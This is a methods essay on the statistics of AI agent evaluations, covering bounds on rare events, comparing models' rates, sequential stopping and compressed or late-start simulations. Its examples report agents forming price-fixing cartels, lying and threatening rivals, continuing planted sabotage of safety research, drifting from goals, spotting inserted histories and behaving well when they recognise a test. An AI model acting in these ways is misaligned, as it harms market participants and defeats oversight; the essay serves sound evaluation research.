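Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for priors that use existing knowledge. Their example is a new contrast agent, which doctors inject to make X-ray images clearer. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Their prior had an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk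 was below 0.75%. With that prior, the upper bound after the 167 patients was 0.11%.

The beta distribution that fits those two starting judgments has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. By my calculation, this prior gives about a two-thirds chance that the risk is below one in a million, which is a stronger assumption than the two judgments seem to be.

Few doctors would have agreed to that if asked directly. So before using a prior, an experimenter should check both its average and what it implies about very small rates.

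Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious-looking bound can mislead when used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate put the chance that she had the disorder at about 2%, while using the best estimate of that rate put it at about 5%. Similarly, assuming a high false-flag rate for a judge that reads transcripts makes a real event easier to dismiss.

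A reader who distrusts priors can ask how far a result should shift the odds between two stated rates, which is the approach Kaur takes. To compare 10% with 5%, we divide the probability of the result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower one. For five clean runs this is

(0.90 / 0.95)^5 = 0.76,

so the odds in favor of the higher rate fall by only about a quarter. Cutting them by a factor of ten would take 43 clean runs. But if the alternative to 5% is 50%, the ratio is 0.04, and the same five runs cut the odds by a factor of 25. Five clean runs are good evidence that a behavior is not routine and very weak evidence that it is rare.

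By the same reasoning, a record with one event can count in a model's favor. One event in 60 runs is about 12 times as likely at a rate of 5% as at 10%, because at 10% we would expect six. Kaur treats whether the model is capable of the behavior at all as a separate question, and a clean record provides little evidence about that.

### Borrowing runs from earlier models

When a developer releases a new version of a model, the upper bound on how often it shows the behavior depends on how much weight the old version's runs get. Suppose the old version had 40 clean runs and the new one has five. The new runs alone give an upper bound of 45%, while all 45 together give 6.4%. If each old run counts as a quarter of a new one, the total is equivalent to 15 clean runs, and the bound is 18%. We can't determine from the five new runs which weighting is right.

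Pooling old runs with new ones is defensible when both used the same event definition, environment, run length and judge, and when every old run is counted, including the unfavorable ones. There must also be reason to think the rate changes little between versions, which is the hardest condition to meet. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the engineer Lorenzo Strigini on this kind of inference, which assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A new model changes the system. Andon Labs found none of the deceptive conduct in Claude Opus 4.8 that earlier models had shown, so including the earlier models' runs would have made the new model look worse than it was. The more dangerous mistake is the opposite one, where a clean record from an old model could hide a fault in a new one.

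If Andon Labs counted events in the five runs of each of the 63 models on its leaderboard, the spread between related versions would give a rough idea of how much weight to give old runs. Until someone does this, the main claim should be based on the new runs alone. The experimenter can report the pooled bound beside it, along with the weight given to the old runs.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

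Engineers faced the same arithmetic when they tried to show that self-driving cars were safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. In the United States, that rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They used the detection formula with a mile in place of a run:

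n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

More common harms take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that it met that standard by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. Similarly, thirty runs may be plenty for learning whether an AI agent lies to suppliers but almost useless for learning whether it would ever seize control of a market.

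Kalra and Paddock stress that 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% of its value would require about

(1.96 / 0.20)² = 96

deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. For an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs, a similar calculation gives about 860 runs. Detecting the behavior takes 29. A study with enough runs to find a behavior is therefore still far too small to say precisely how common it is.

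They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. They called for other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing, and for regulation that developers and governments would revise as evidence came in.

### From the tested condition to real deployments

A bound applies only to the condition that produced it. Kaur notes that an observed rate depends on the model, how the evaluator tries to elicit the behavior, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate for the same model. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* similarly limits its result to the kinds of component it sampled. But people who deploy an agent want to know how it will behave in situations that nobody tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers need evidence that hazardous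 behavior is absent even under conditions the evaluation didn't include, which no number of runs in a single condition can provide.

Varying the prompt helps, but it changes what the bound describes. Thirty clean runs spread evenly over six prompts give a bound of 9.5% for the average across those prompts. Each prompt has only five runs, so the bound for any single prompt is 45%. Repetition helps even less if the agent recognizes the simulation and behaves well because of it. All 30 runs may then be clean for that reason, and another 300 would not show what the agent does when it believes the money is real.

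The bound also applies only to the length of the run. If the hazard is constant, 30 clean one-year runs put an upper bound of 18% on the rate over two years. If the hazard rises with the square of time, as in the Weibull example with shape 3, the bound is 55%. Thirty clean one-month runs give the same 9.5% bound as 30 clean one-year runs, but it is a bound on the monthly rate, and with a constant hazard it allows a rate of up to 70% over a year.

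Runs that derailed early need a separate calculation. In the original Vending-Bench, only three of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs made any money. If none of the five had contained an event, the upper bound on the event rate across all runs would be 45%. The bound would rise to 63% for the more worrying case of an agent that has acquired something to misuse, because only the three runs that made money would count.

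Even a low rate can produce many events when many copies of an agent are deployed. If 1% of one-year runs contain an event and 10,000 businesses each use the agent for a comparable year, about 100 of them should have at least one event. If the deployments are independent, the number will usually fall between 80 and 120. They may not be independent, because copies of the same model can respond in the same way to the same trigger, such as a change in the market. The expected number would still be about 100, but the events could happen at the same time.

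A clean test record gives less comfort at this scale than it seems to. With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one event in the next m runs after n clean ones is

m / (n + m + 1).

Assuming a uniform prior on the event rate, there is a 49% chance of an event in the next 30 runs after 30 clean ones, and a 97% chance of at least one in 10,000 deployments after 299 clean runs. These figures are probably too high because the uniform prior is pessimistic about rare behavior, but a 1% bound still allows for 100 affected businesses among the 10,000. The rate would have to be about 1 in 195,000 for a 95% chance that none is affected, and showing that by repetition alone would take about 584,000 clean runs.

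## Comparing two models, and adding runs in stages

To find out whether a new model behaves worse than the old one, a developer has to estimate the difference between their per-run rates of the behavior. Both rates are uncertain, so establishing a difference usually takes many more runs than seeing the behavior once.

### Nine cartels against four

In June 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. The observed rate is 75% for Fable 5, with an exact 95% interval of 43% to 95%, and 33% for Opus 4.8, with an interval of 10% to 65%. Although these intervals overlap, the two rates could still differ significantly.

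Fisher's exact test looks at the difference directly. It starts from the total, which is 13 runs with a cartel out of 24. If the choice of model made no difference, those 13 would fall among the 24 runs at random. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that exactly nine belong to Fable 5 is

C(12, 9) × C(12, 4) / C(24, 13) = 220 × 495 / 2,496,144 = 0.044.

Adding the probabilities of the more lopsided splits, with 10, 11 or 12 cartel runs for Fable 5, gives 0.050. Including the equally lopsided splits where Opus 4.8 has more cartel runs doubles this to 0.10. This is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this uneven if the two models had the same rate. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant.

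With ten cartel runs for Fable 5 instead of nine, p would be 0.036, and with eight it would be 0.22. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which Fable 5 refused a cartel invitation in writing but privately planned to match its competitors' higher prices. Some definitions of a cartel would include this and others would not, so the classification of one such case among the 24 runs could determine whether the result is significant.

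The choice of test matters as much. Fisher's test is conservative when counts are small. For the same counts, a chi-squared test gives p = 0.04, and a one-sided Fisher test, which checks only whether Fable 5 is worse, gives p = 0.0498. An experimenter who chooses the test after seeing the counts can therefore get either a significant or a non-significant result, so the plan should specify the test.

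A p-value of 0.10 is also not evidence that the models are equally prone to collude. With a uniform prior for each rate, there is a 98% probability that Fable 5's rate is higher, so the counts are fairly good evidence that it colludes more often in these simulations. But the size of the difference is very uncertain, with a standard 95% interval running from about 2 to 67 percentage points.

### How many runs a comparison needs

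If the true rates were 75% and 33%, a study with 12 runs of each model would have a power of only 42% with Fisher's test. For a power of 80%, the usual formula for the number of runs per model is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The factor 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 sets the power. This gives 22 runs of each model, or about 25 with Fisher's test. The costs in the table assume the fees of $104 to $810 per simulated year that Andon Labs published for Vending-Bench 2.

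| True per-run rates | Runs of each model | Cost for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 33% | 22 | $4,600 to $36,000 |
| 50% and 10% | 20 | $4,200 to $32,000 |
| 20% and 5% | 76 | $16,000 to $123,000 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 | $41,000 to $322,000 |
| 5% and 1% | 285 | $59,000 to $462,000 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 | $90,000 to $705,000 |

Even a fivefold difference between two models is hard to detect when the behavior is rare. If the rates are 5% and 1%, the gap is only four percentage points, and detecting it takes about 285 runs of each model, which would produce about 14 events for one and three for the other. Fisher's test would need about 330. Only 59 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing the 5% behavior at least once, so most experiments that are large enough to find a rare behavior are too small to compare its rate between models.

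### Differences besides the model

A significant difference between two sets of runs might come from something other than the model, such as reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. In May 2026, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 performed much better in Vending-Bench 2 at "High" effort than at "Max". At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and had to condense its history more than twice as often. The company hypothesizes that the extra tokens made the agent reach its memory limit more often.

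An agent that forgets more may find it harder to keep a cartel together, or may forget that it had decided against joining one. The summary of the June post gives the cartel counts without the effort levels, and a different mix of levels could alone create a difference between the models. If both models formed cartels in 60% of runs at "High" and 20% at "Max", a model with ten runs at "High" and two at "Max" would have an expected rate of 53%, while a model with two at "High" and ten at "Max" would have an expected rate of 27%.

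These labels are also easy to mix up. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench from "max" to "high", according to the card's changelog. The experimenter should use the same level for both models, or run both at every level and compare them at each one.

Another difference is how much the agents talk. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. If every email had the same small chance of starting a cartel, six times as many emails would raise a per-run rate of 33% to

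1 − 0.67⁶ = 0.91,

which is more than the 75% observed. The volume of email could therefore account for the whole gap in the cartel counts. Andon Labs doubts that it explains everything, because the share of emails that coordinated prices was also more than twice as high for Fable 5. By themselves, though, the cartel counts don't show that Fable 5 is more inclined to collude at each opportunity.

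Whether a model forms a cartel also depends on the other models in the game. In the arena games, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 accepted Fable 5's invitations to collude and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 might never have formed a cartel if its only competitors had been copies of GPT-5.5. Andon Labs later put Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 together in four arena games, and none colluded, but we can't tell what each would have done with a partner as eager to collude as Fable 5.

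In a fair comparison, both models face the same rivals but play in separate games. If they shared a game, a cartel between them would add one to both counts, which would violate the assumption in Fisher's test that the runs are independent.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Suppose the true rates are 60% and 40%, and a study runs each model 12 times. With Fisher's test, the result can be significant only if the counts differ by at least five runs, or 42 percentage points, and in most cases they have to differ by six. The study will therefore either miss the true difference of 20 points or overstate it.

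The power of this study is about 10%. When the first model is found to be significantly worse, the observed difference averages 55 points, almost three times the true difference. About one in 180 significant results makes the better model look worse. That share approaches one half as the true difference shrinks to zero.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described this problem in 2014 and called the two mistakes Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. They recommended that researchers calculate the risk of each using an effect size that is plausible from outside evidence, rather than the one the study found.

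This advice applies to the calculation of 22 to 25 runs above, which treats the observed cartel rates as the true ones. If people noticed the June result partly because the gap was so large, the true gap is probably smaller. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, a follow-up study would need 97 runs of each model. With 25 of each, its power would be about 24%, and it would probably fail to replicate a real difference.

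A company that tests several models for several kinds of misconduct and writes about the most striking contrast selects for results that chance has inflated, just as filtering for significance does. Publishing the counts for every behavior the company looked for, including the unremarkable ones, would help.

### Getting more out of the same budget

An experimenter can make a comparison more precise without buying more runs, but each way of doing so relies on an assumption.

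**Shared randomness.** Both models can run on the same set of environment seeds, so both face the same weather, customers and supplier prices. The experimenter then compares the two runs on each seed. If the outcomes of paired runs have equal variances and a correlation of r, pairing reduces the number of runs needed by a fraction r. With r = 0.3, for example, 70 paired runs give the same precision as 100 unpaired runs.

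Pairing assumes that a seed keeps its effect after the agents start acting differently, which is doubtful for events late in a year. The possible gain is also limited for rare behavior. With rates of 5% and 1%, pairing would save only about a third of the runs even in the best case, where the worse model misbehaves on every seed on which the better one does. Pairing also means testing half as many different seeds, so the results cover less of the variation in the environment.

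The results for each seed have to be available because the cartel totals, nine for Fable 5 and four for Opus 4.8, are compatible with different p-values. Suppose that both models had used the same 12 seeds. Only seeds on which one model formed a cartel and the other did not would help to tell them apart. If Fable 5 also formed a cartel on all four of the seeds where Opus 4.8 did, there would be five such seeds, all with a cartel only from Fable 5, and p would be 0.06. If both models formed a cartel on only one seed, Fable 5 alone would have formed one on eight seeds and Opus 4.8 alone on three, and p would be 0.23.

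**Matched starting states.** Two agents can also start from the same saved point, such as month six of a business that has a large cash reserve and a rival that depends on it for supplies. Every run then contains an opportunity for acquisitive behavior, and differences in business skill no longer determine which agent reaches one.

AISI used a similar method in tests that Anthropic reports. It gave each model a history in which an agent had already begun to sabotage AI safety research, and let the model continue from there. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. All models ran at the same temperature and reasoning setting. Without such a history, Mythos 5 did not sabotage anything. Separating 14% from 1% takes only about 64 attempts per model, so this comparison is feasible even when a comparison without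 the history may not be.

Starting runs from a planted history assumes that the agents would reach that state by themselves. AISI warns that a model may never encounter these histories in real use. The agent may also treat an inherited history differently from its own. A difference between models that appears only from a planted starting point is evidence of how they handle that situation, but the experimenter still needs ordinary runs to learn how often the situation arises.

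**A graded outcome.** A yes-or-no count gives the same score to an agent that never mentioned prices and one whose cartel collapsed because its partner backed out. A graded scale could give one point for proposing a cartel, two for reaching an agreement, three for raising prices under it and four for threatening anyone who leaves. Opus 4.8 would have scored four in one run described by Andon Labs, in which it agreed to a cartel, raised its core drink prices by about 34% and frequently threatened other agents with a price war.

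Comparing graded scores can take far fewer runs than comparing yes-or-no counts. Suppose the scores are bell-shaped, with a small shift between the two models, and a run counts as a yes if its score exceeds some threshold. If 10% of runs exceed the threshold, the yes-or-no count needs about three times as many runs as the full score to detect the same shift. If only 1% exceed it, the count needs about 14 times as many.

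A graded score works only if the lower steps lead to the serious act, and they may not. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the company tried to make it. A scale that placed fraud above lying would have predicted some fraud. The final bank balance, which Andon Labs already reports, is graded too, but it mostly measures how well the agent runs a business. It is safest to report the graded score beside the yes-or-no count and to choose the scale before the runs.

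**Partial pooling.** If the experimenter compares the models in several scenarios, each scenario can borrow information from the others. The estimate for one scenario becomes

w × (its own difference) + (1 − w) × (average difference),

with w = τ² / (τ² + s²). Here τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between scenarios, and s is the standard error of the scenario's own estimate. A noisy scenario gets a small weight w and moves closer to the average.

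In the cartel comparison, the difference was 42 points with a standard error of about 18. Suppose the average difference across other business scenarios was 10 points. If the true differences usually lie within about 10 points of that average (τ = 10), the pooled estimate for the cartel scenario is 17 points. If they vary more widely (τ = 30), the estimate is 33 points. Pooling therefore counteracts the exaggeration that comes from picking the most striking scenario.

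It assumes that nothing known beforehand sets one scenario apart. The estimate for a simulation in which agents can email their rivals should therefore not use data from simulations in which they can't. With only three or four scenarios, the data barely determine τ, so the result depends mostly on its prior.

A simpler use of several scenarios is to give every model the same ones. The automated audits in the Anthropic document, which Meridian Labs and AISI ran with an open-source tool, averaged each model's scores over the same 173 scenario descriptions, so a model could not look better merely because it was given milder scenarios.

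### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

When runs cost hundreds of dollars, stopping early once the answer is clear can save money. But an experimenter who tests after every few runs and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will get too many false positives. The observed difference between two identical models fluctuates by chance, and each test is another opportunity for it to be large enough to look significant. Stopping then prevents later runs from bringing it back down.

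Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 how repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm in normally distributed data. At the 5% level, the chance is 5% with one test, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, and with unlimited testing a false alarm is certain. A single Fisher's test has a lower false-alarm rate when samples are small, but repeated testing raises that rate too.

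Adding runs after an interesting result can also bias the final rate if the earlier runs are counted. Andon Labs was right to run more arena games after Fable 5 had started every cartel in the first five, but those five should not count toward the final rate. Suppose a behavior occurs in half of all runs, and an experimenter adds 24 runs only when it appears in all of the first five. The 24 new runs will average 50%, while all 29 together will average 59%.

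### A rule that allows early stopping

The oldest solution is to fix the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. With five equally spaced tests, requiring p below about 0.016 at each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Newer methods allow a test after every pair of runs. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one for comparing robot control programs, where researchers often have only 10 to 60 trials. The method keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies X by

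1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old program, between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly one pair can move the evidence. The experimenter may stop and declare the new program better as soon as X reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For 5%, that means X = 20.

We can think of X as a gambler's money. If the new program is no better than the old one, every bet is fair or unfavorable, so a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. This limit holds however often the gambler checks the total. ξ may change between pairs, but only in response to earlier results.

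In a study of cartels, r would be 1 for a run with a cartel and 0 for a run without one. With ξ = 0.5, each pair in which only Fable 5 formed a cartel multiplies X by 1.5, each pair in which only Opus 4.8 did halves it, and all other pairs leave it unchanged. If the 12 runs of each model had contained five pairs in which only Fable 5 formed a cartel and none in which only Opus 4.8 did, X would have reached 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. The experimenter would then continue, and three more such pairs in a row would take X past the threshold of 20. This version tests only for a higher rate in Fable 5. Testing in both directions takes two such measures, each with a threshold of 40.

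Snyder and colleagues applied the method to existing data on robots doing household and workshop tasks. In five simulated tasks, the original researchers had run each of two programs 200 times per task. With scores that gave partial credit for six to eight levels of progress, the method used 70% fewer trials in total. It needed only 10 trials of each program on one task, but on another it hadn't reached a decision after all 200. On five tasks with real robots, it used 40% to 45% fewer trials.

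Much of this saving came from partial credit. With yes-or-no scores, early stopping saved 25% to 35% of the simulated trials and 20% to 25% of the real-robot trials. The savings are also measured against the number of trials the original researchers chose, which was far more than the easy tasks needed. A study that had calculated its size in advance would have saved less.

The saving is likely to be smaller still for rare behavior in AI agents. With per-run rates of 5% and 1%, about 94% of pairs have the same outcome in both runs, so they add nothing to X. Even with the best choice of ξ, X would take roughly 200 pairs on average to reach 20. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size and 80% power needs about 225 pairs.

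Snyder and colleagues assume that every trial draws its conditions independently from the same distribution. This assumption fails if the provider of a hosted model updates it during the study, or if later runs inherit accounts from earlier ones. Testing after every pair also gives up most of the time saved by running in parallel. A reasonable compromise is to start ten pairs at once and update X when all ten have finished. The plan should also set a maximum number of runs in case X never reaches the threshold.

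A sequential rule limits how often a study wrongly concludes that one model is worse, but it does not make the observed difference accurate. A study that stops early usually does so when chance has widened the gap between the models, so its estimate of the difference is too large. Small studies that happen to reach significance overestimate differences for the same reason.

### Stopping at the first event

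If a study only needs to know whether a behavior can happen at all, stopping at the first verified event is efficient, because no later run can undo the finding that this condition can produce the behavior. If the per-run rate is 10%, the first event takes ten runs on average.

The same runs give a bad estimate of the rate. If the first event comes in run N, the obvious estimate is 1/N, which is 100% if the event comes in the first run and 50% if it comes in the second. For a true rate p, the average of these estimates is

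−p × ln(p) / (1 − p).

| True per-run rate | Average estimate when stopping at the first event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 4.7% |

The exaggeration grows as the behavior becomes rarer, from 2.6 times the true rate at 10% to 4.7 times at 1%. It happens because the last run always contains an event. An experimenter with a fixed number of runs would have continued after that run and probably seen several without an event.

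If the experimenter decides beforehand to stop at the k-th event, with k at least 2, the raw rate k / N can be corrected to (k − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of runs. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1945 that the corrected rate is exactly right on average. If the third event comes in run 30, the raw rate is 10% and the corrected rate is 2/29, or 6.9%. With k = 1 the formula gives zero whenever N is more than one, so a study that stopped at its first event is of little use for estimating a rate.

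An experimenter who wants to know both whether the behavior exists and how often it occurs can divide the study into two parts. The first is a search that stops at the first event, which shows that the behavior exists. The experimenter then measures the rate in a new set of runs, whose size is fixed before it starts, and excludes the run that ended the search from the calculation.

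## Compressing time

If a study needs 59 simulated years but its budget covers only ten, the experimenter needs a cheaper way to simulate the long period. The experimenter can skip the clock ahead, make each step cover more time, or fit more opportunities into each day. Other options are to start the run late, with a history already in place, or to observe only the opening weeks and predict the rest. Each method leaves something out, and the result applies to a full-length run only if the missing part does not affect the behavior.

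### How engineers test products quickly

Manufacturers often have only months to test parts that must last for years. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, 14 times as many, the median life falls to about ten months.

This calculation assumes that the bearing survives the same number of loads however quickly they are applied. The assumption would fail for a toaster that had no time to cool between cycles, because the heat could change how many cycles it survives. It also fails for some copier parts, which last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

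The main rule is that an accelerated test must produce the same kind of failure as ordinary use. In one study of light-emitting diodes, a new kind of failure appeared at the highest temperature and current. When engineers included those results, their estimates of the diodes' life under normal conditions were physically impossible.

Even when a test produces the right kind of failure, the acceleration factor may be uncertain. Escobar and Meeker describe an adhesive-bonded part meant for use at 50 °C and tested at 120 °C. An hour of testing is equivalent to between 13 and 46 hours of use, depending on how strongly the underlying reaction responds to heat. Engineers can at least take the form of that relationship from chemistry. No comparable law describes how a language model's conduct changes when a simulation moves faster, so the factor has to come from experiments on agents.

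### A clock that jumps

In Vending-Bench, each tool call moves the simulated time forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. Another tool skips to the next morning. A run that covers 120 simulated days in 5 to 10 hours is about 300 to 600 times faster than real time. This shortens the experiment but doesn't reduce token use, because the agent still has to make every decision.

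It also gives different models different amounts of exposure. The cap of 2,000 messages allows about 1,000 calls to the model. Those calls would cover three and a half days at five simulated minutes each, or 208 days at five hours each. Backlund and Petersson report that o3-mini lasted the longest, at 222 days. Judging by their published averages, runs with Claude 3.5 Haiku covered about 60 days.

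Suppose both models had the same hazard of 0.1% per simulated day. A 222-day run would contain an event 20% of the time and a 60-day run 6% of the time, so o3-mini would seem more than three times as prone to the behavior. If the hazard depended on the number of messages instead, two runs of 2,000 messages would be comparable even if they covered different periods. Vending-Bench 2 fixes the length at one year, but the number of messages still varies. It makes sense to report the rate both per simulated day and per message.

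A jumping clock also lets an agent idle through long periods in few calls. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day instead of trying to make sales. An agent could pass a whole year this way in 365 calls, and the run would be recorded as a full year of exposure despite offering almost no opportunities for acquisitive behavior.

Skipping empty hours changes little for the agent, which gets the time only from the text it receives. But the simulated date may run ahead of the real one. Vending-Bench agents search the live internet, so an agent in a simulated October might find no page newer than February and conclude that it is in a test. Emergence World uses live news and New York time, which avoids this problem if the simulation runs at normal speed. Akkil and colleagues describe its 15 days as real time in one place and simulated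 time in another, so it is unclear whether it ran at normal speed.

### Coarser steps

An experiment can also simulate time in larger steps, so that one decision stands for many. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a stock portfolio in steps of one quarter of a year. At each step, the agent received new prices and used most of its tools at least once. Thirty steps covered seven and a half years, and the researchers were able to run 20 seeds for each condition.

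One of the tests by Arike and colleagues examined something close to acquisitive behavior. The agent had a final goal, such as reducing emissions, but first had to pursue profit as a means to it. The test measured whether the agent kept pursuing profit after it had made enough. All four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, strayed further from the final goal when the profit-seeking phase was longer. These models are long out of date, but a test with a shorter profit-seeking phase would have understated the problem.

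The disadvantage of coarse steps is that the agent makes fewer decisions. Suppose it has a 1% chance of misusing its position at each decision. Over a year, the chance of at least one misuse is

1 − 0.99^365 = 97%

with daily decisions, but only 41% with weekly decisions, 11% with monthly ones and 4% with quarterly ones. If the hazard depends on calendar time instead, the step size makes no difference. The experimenter can find out which is closer to the truth by running the same condition with two step sizes.

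Coarse steps also rule out schemes that unfold within a step. An agent that acts once a quarter cannot undercut a rival for a week, wait for it to run out of cash and then offer it a supply contract. It may be able to order all of this in a single plan, but it would not have to decide whether to continue after seeing the damage. Each decision also involves more money, which could make the agent more careful or more tempted.

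### More opportunities per simulated day

The experimenter can instead make the important decisions more frequent, like the extra loads in the washing machine. If a vending agent normally negotiates 20 wholesale contracts a year, it would negotiate 20 in 26 days in an environment with 14 times as many. If the agent is equally likely to corner a rival at each negotiation in both environments, those 26 days are equivalent to a normal year.

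To allow for the possibility that extra opportunities count for less, engineers often use

acceleration factor = (test rate / normal rate)^p.

Making opportunities 14 times as frequent speeds up the test by a factor of 14 if p = 1, but by only 3.7 if p = 0.5, in which case the 26 days are equivalent to about 97. Engineers estimate p by testing at two or more rates.

This is hard for rare events. Even with ten event-containing runs at each of two rates, the acceleration factor is uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. If 10% of runs at the normal rate contain an event, collecting ten such runs also takes about 100 simulated years of the runs the design was supposed to replace. False statements to suppliers are common enough to measure p with fewer runs, but p may differ for rarer acts.

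An agent that reaches its twentieth negotiation after 26 days has had less time to save money, and its rivals have had less time to become dependent on it. A compressed run may therefore miss behavior that requires a strong position. A steady stream of desperate rivals is also a scripted temptation, so the measured rate describes only how the agent responds to temptation. It may also look like a test to the agent.

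### Starting from a late state

A late start addresses the problem of the agent's weak early position. The experimenter sets the environment to month nine, for example, with the money, stock and contacts of an established business, and gives the agent a history that explains them. Running only the last three months costs about a quarter as much as running the whole year.

The history includes the agent's records as well as its messages. Vending-Bench agents can keep notes in three kinds of database, and agents in Emergence World have a record of events, a diary and a list of relationships with levels of trust. If the history includes the bank balance but not the diary, the agent loses whatever it had concluded about its rivals.

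The safest history is one the same model produced in an earlier run. If the experimenter restores the environment, the notes and the visible messages exactly, the model receives the same next request as it would have without interruption. But someone has to pay for the original nine months, so this saves money only if the saved state is used more than once. Saving money the first time requires a history from a cheaper model or a writer.

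**Histories recorded from another model.** *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the stock-trading simulation to test whether models continue another model's drift. The agent had to maximize profit while messages from stakeholders urged it to care about the environment. Every newer model kept to its goal almost perfectly over 30 steps. The same models then took over after 30 steps by GPT-4o mini, an older model that had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

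The late start therefore produced a failure that the runs from the beginning did not. This finding is important for an agent that will take over work from other agents. If the agent will work alone, the failure is a false alarm as far as these 30-step runs can show, because the newer models did not reach that state by themselves.

All the takeovers in this test also continued a single GPT-4o mini run, so the ten seeds varied only the continuation and can't show how much the result depends on that particular history. In a second environment, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room queue, most models recovered after the takeover. That test used only five seeds, and its task was simpler.

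Menon and colleagues also compared shorter and longer histories. GPT-4o mini first followed a temporary environmental goal for 16 or 32 steps, then continued for ten more steps after the goal had changed to profit. Newer models that took over at that point scored worse after the longer history. They usually bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the old ones, which may explain part of the difference. Suppose that every quarter brought the same budget, prices stayed flat and GPT-4o mini bought only environmental stocks. Ten steps after the takeover, a model that bought correctly but sold nothing would have

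26 / 36 = 72%

of its portfolio in the wrong stocks after the shorter history, and

42 / 52 = 81%

after the longer one. The score would get worse without any change in how the agent behaved. To separate the effect of a longer text from that of a larger inheritance, an experimenter could give two agents the same portfolio with histories of different lengths.

An agent's own history can influence it in a similar way. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after the model had taken 15 steps itself. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Arike and colleagues had already found evidence that models become more prone to copying patterns as the context grows. Starting the agent at a late stage with a short summary instead of the full transcript would remove much of this influence.

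**Invented histories.** An agent may not accept a history written for it as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took models' earlier output and inserted text arguing against the models' usual preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on how it was inserted, and never disowned text it had written. With the strongest prompting, it identified 95% of the changes made to its reasoning.

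In a more realistic test, the inserted history showed an agent already misbehaving, and the researchers asked the model afterwards whether the earlier messages were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 answered no in 88% of cases. The researchers had no misbehaving transcripts that the model had written itself, so this figure has no control. A control matters because, on a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing other models' work almost every time, but it also denied writing most of its own successful work.

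When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong. Even then, the altered history may not have its intended effect. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier answer in the preference test, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the insertion. An agent that similarly abandoned a plan to corner a market, after researchers had written that plan into its history, would look better behaved than one that had made the plan itself.

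Some of the clues are accidental. The testing software Inspect had added hidden tags to some messages when it reloaded them, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for disowning the messages. Backlund and Petersson built Vending-Bench on the same software, so anyone reloading a saved vending business should check the raw requests for such tags. Writing style is another clue, since Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rephrased it, and less often when it imitated the target model's own answers.

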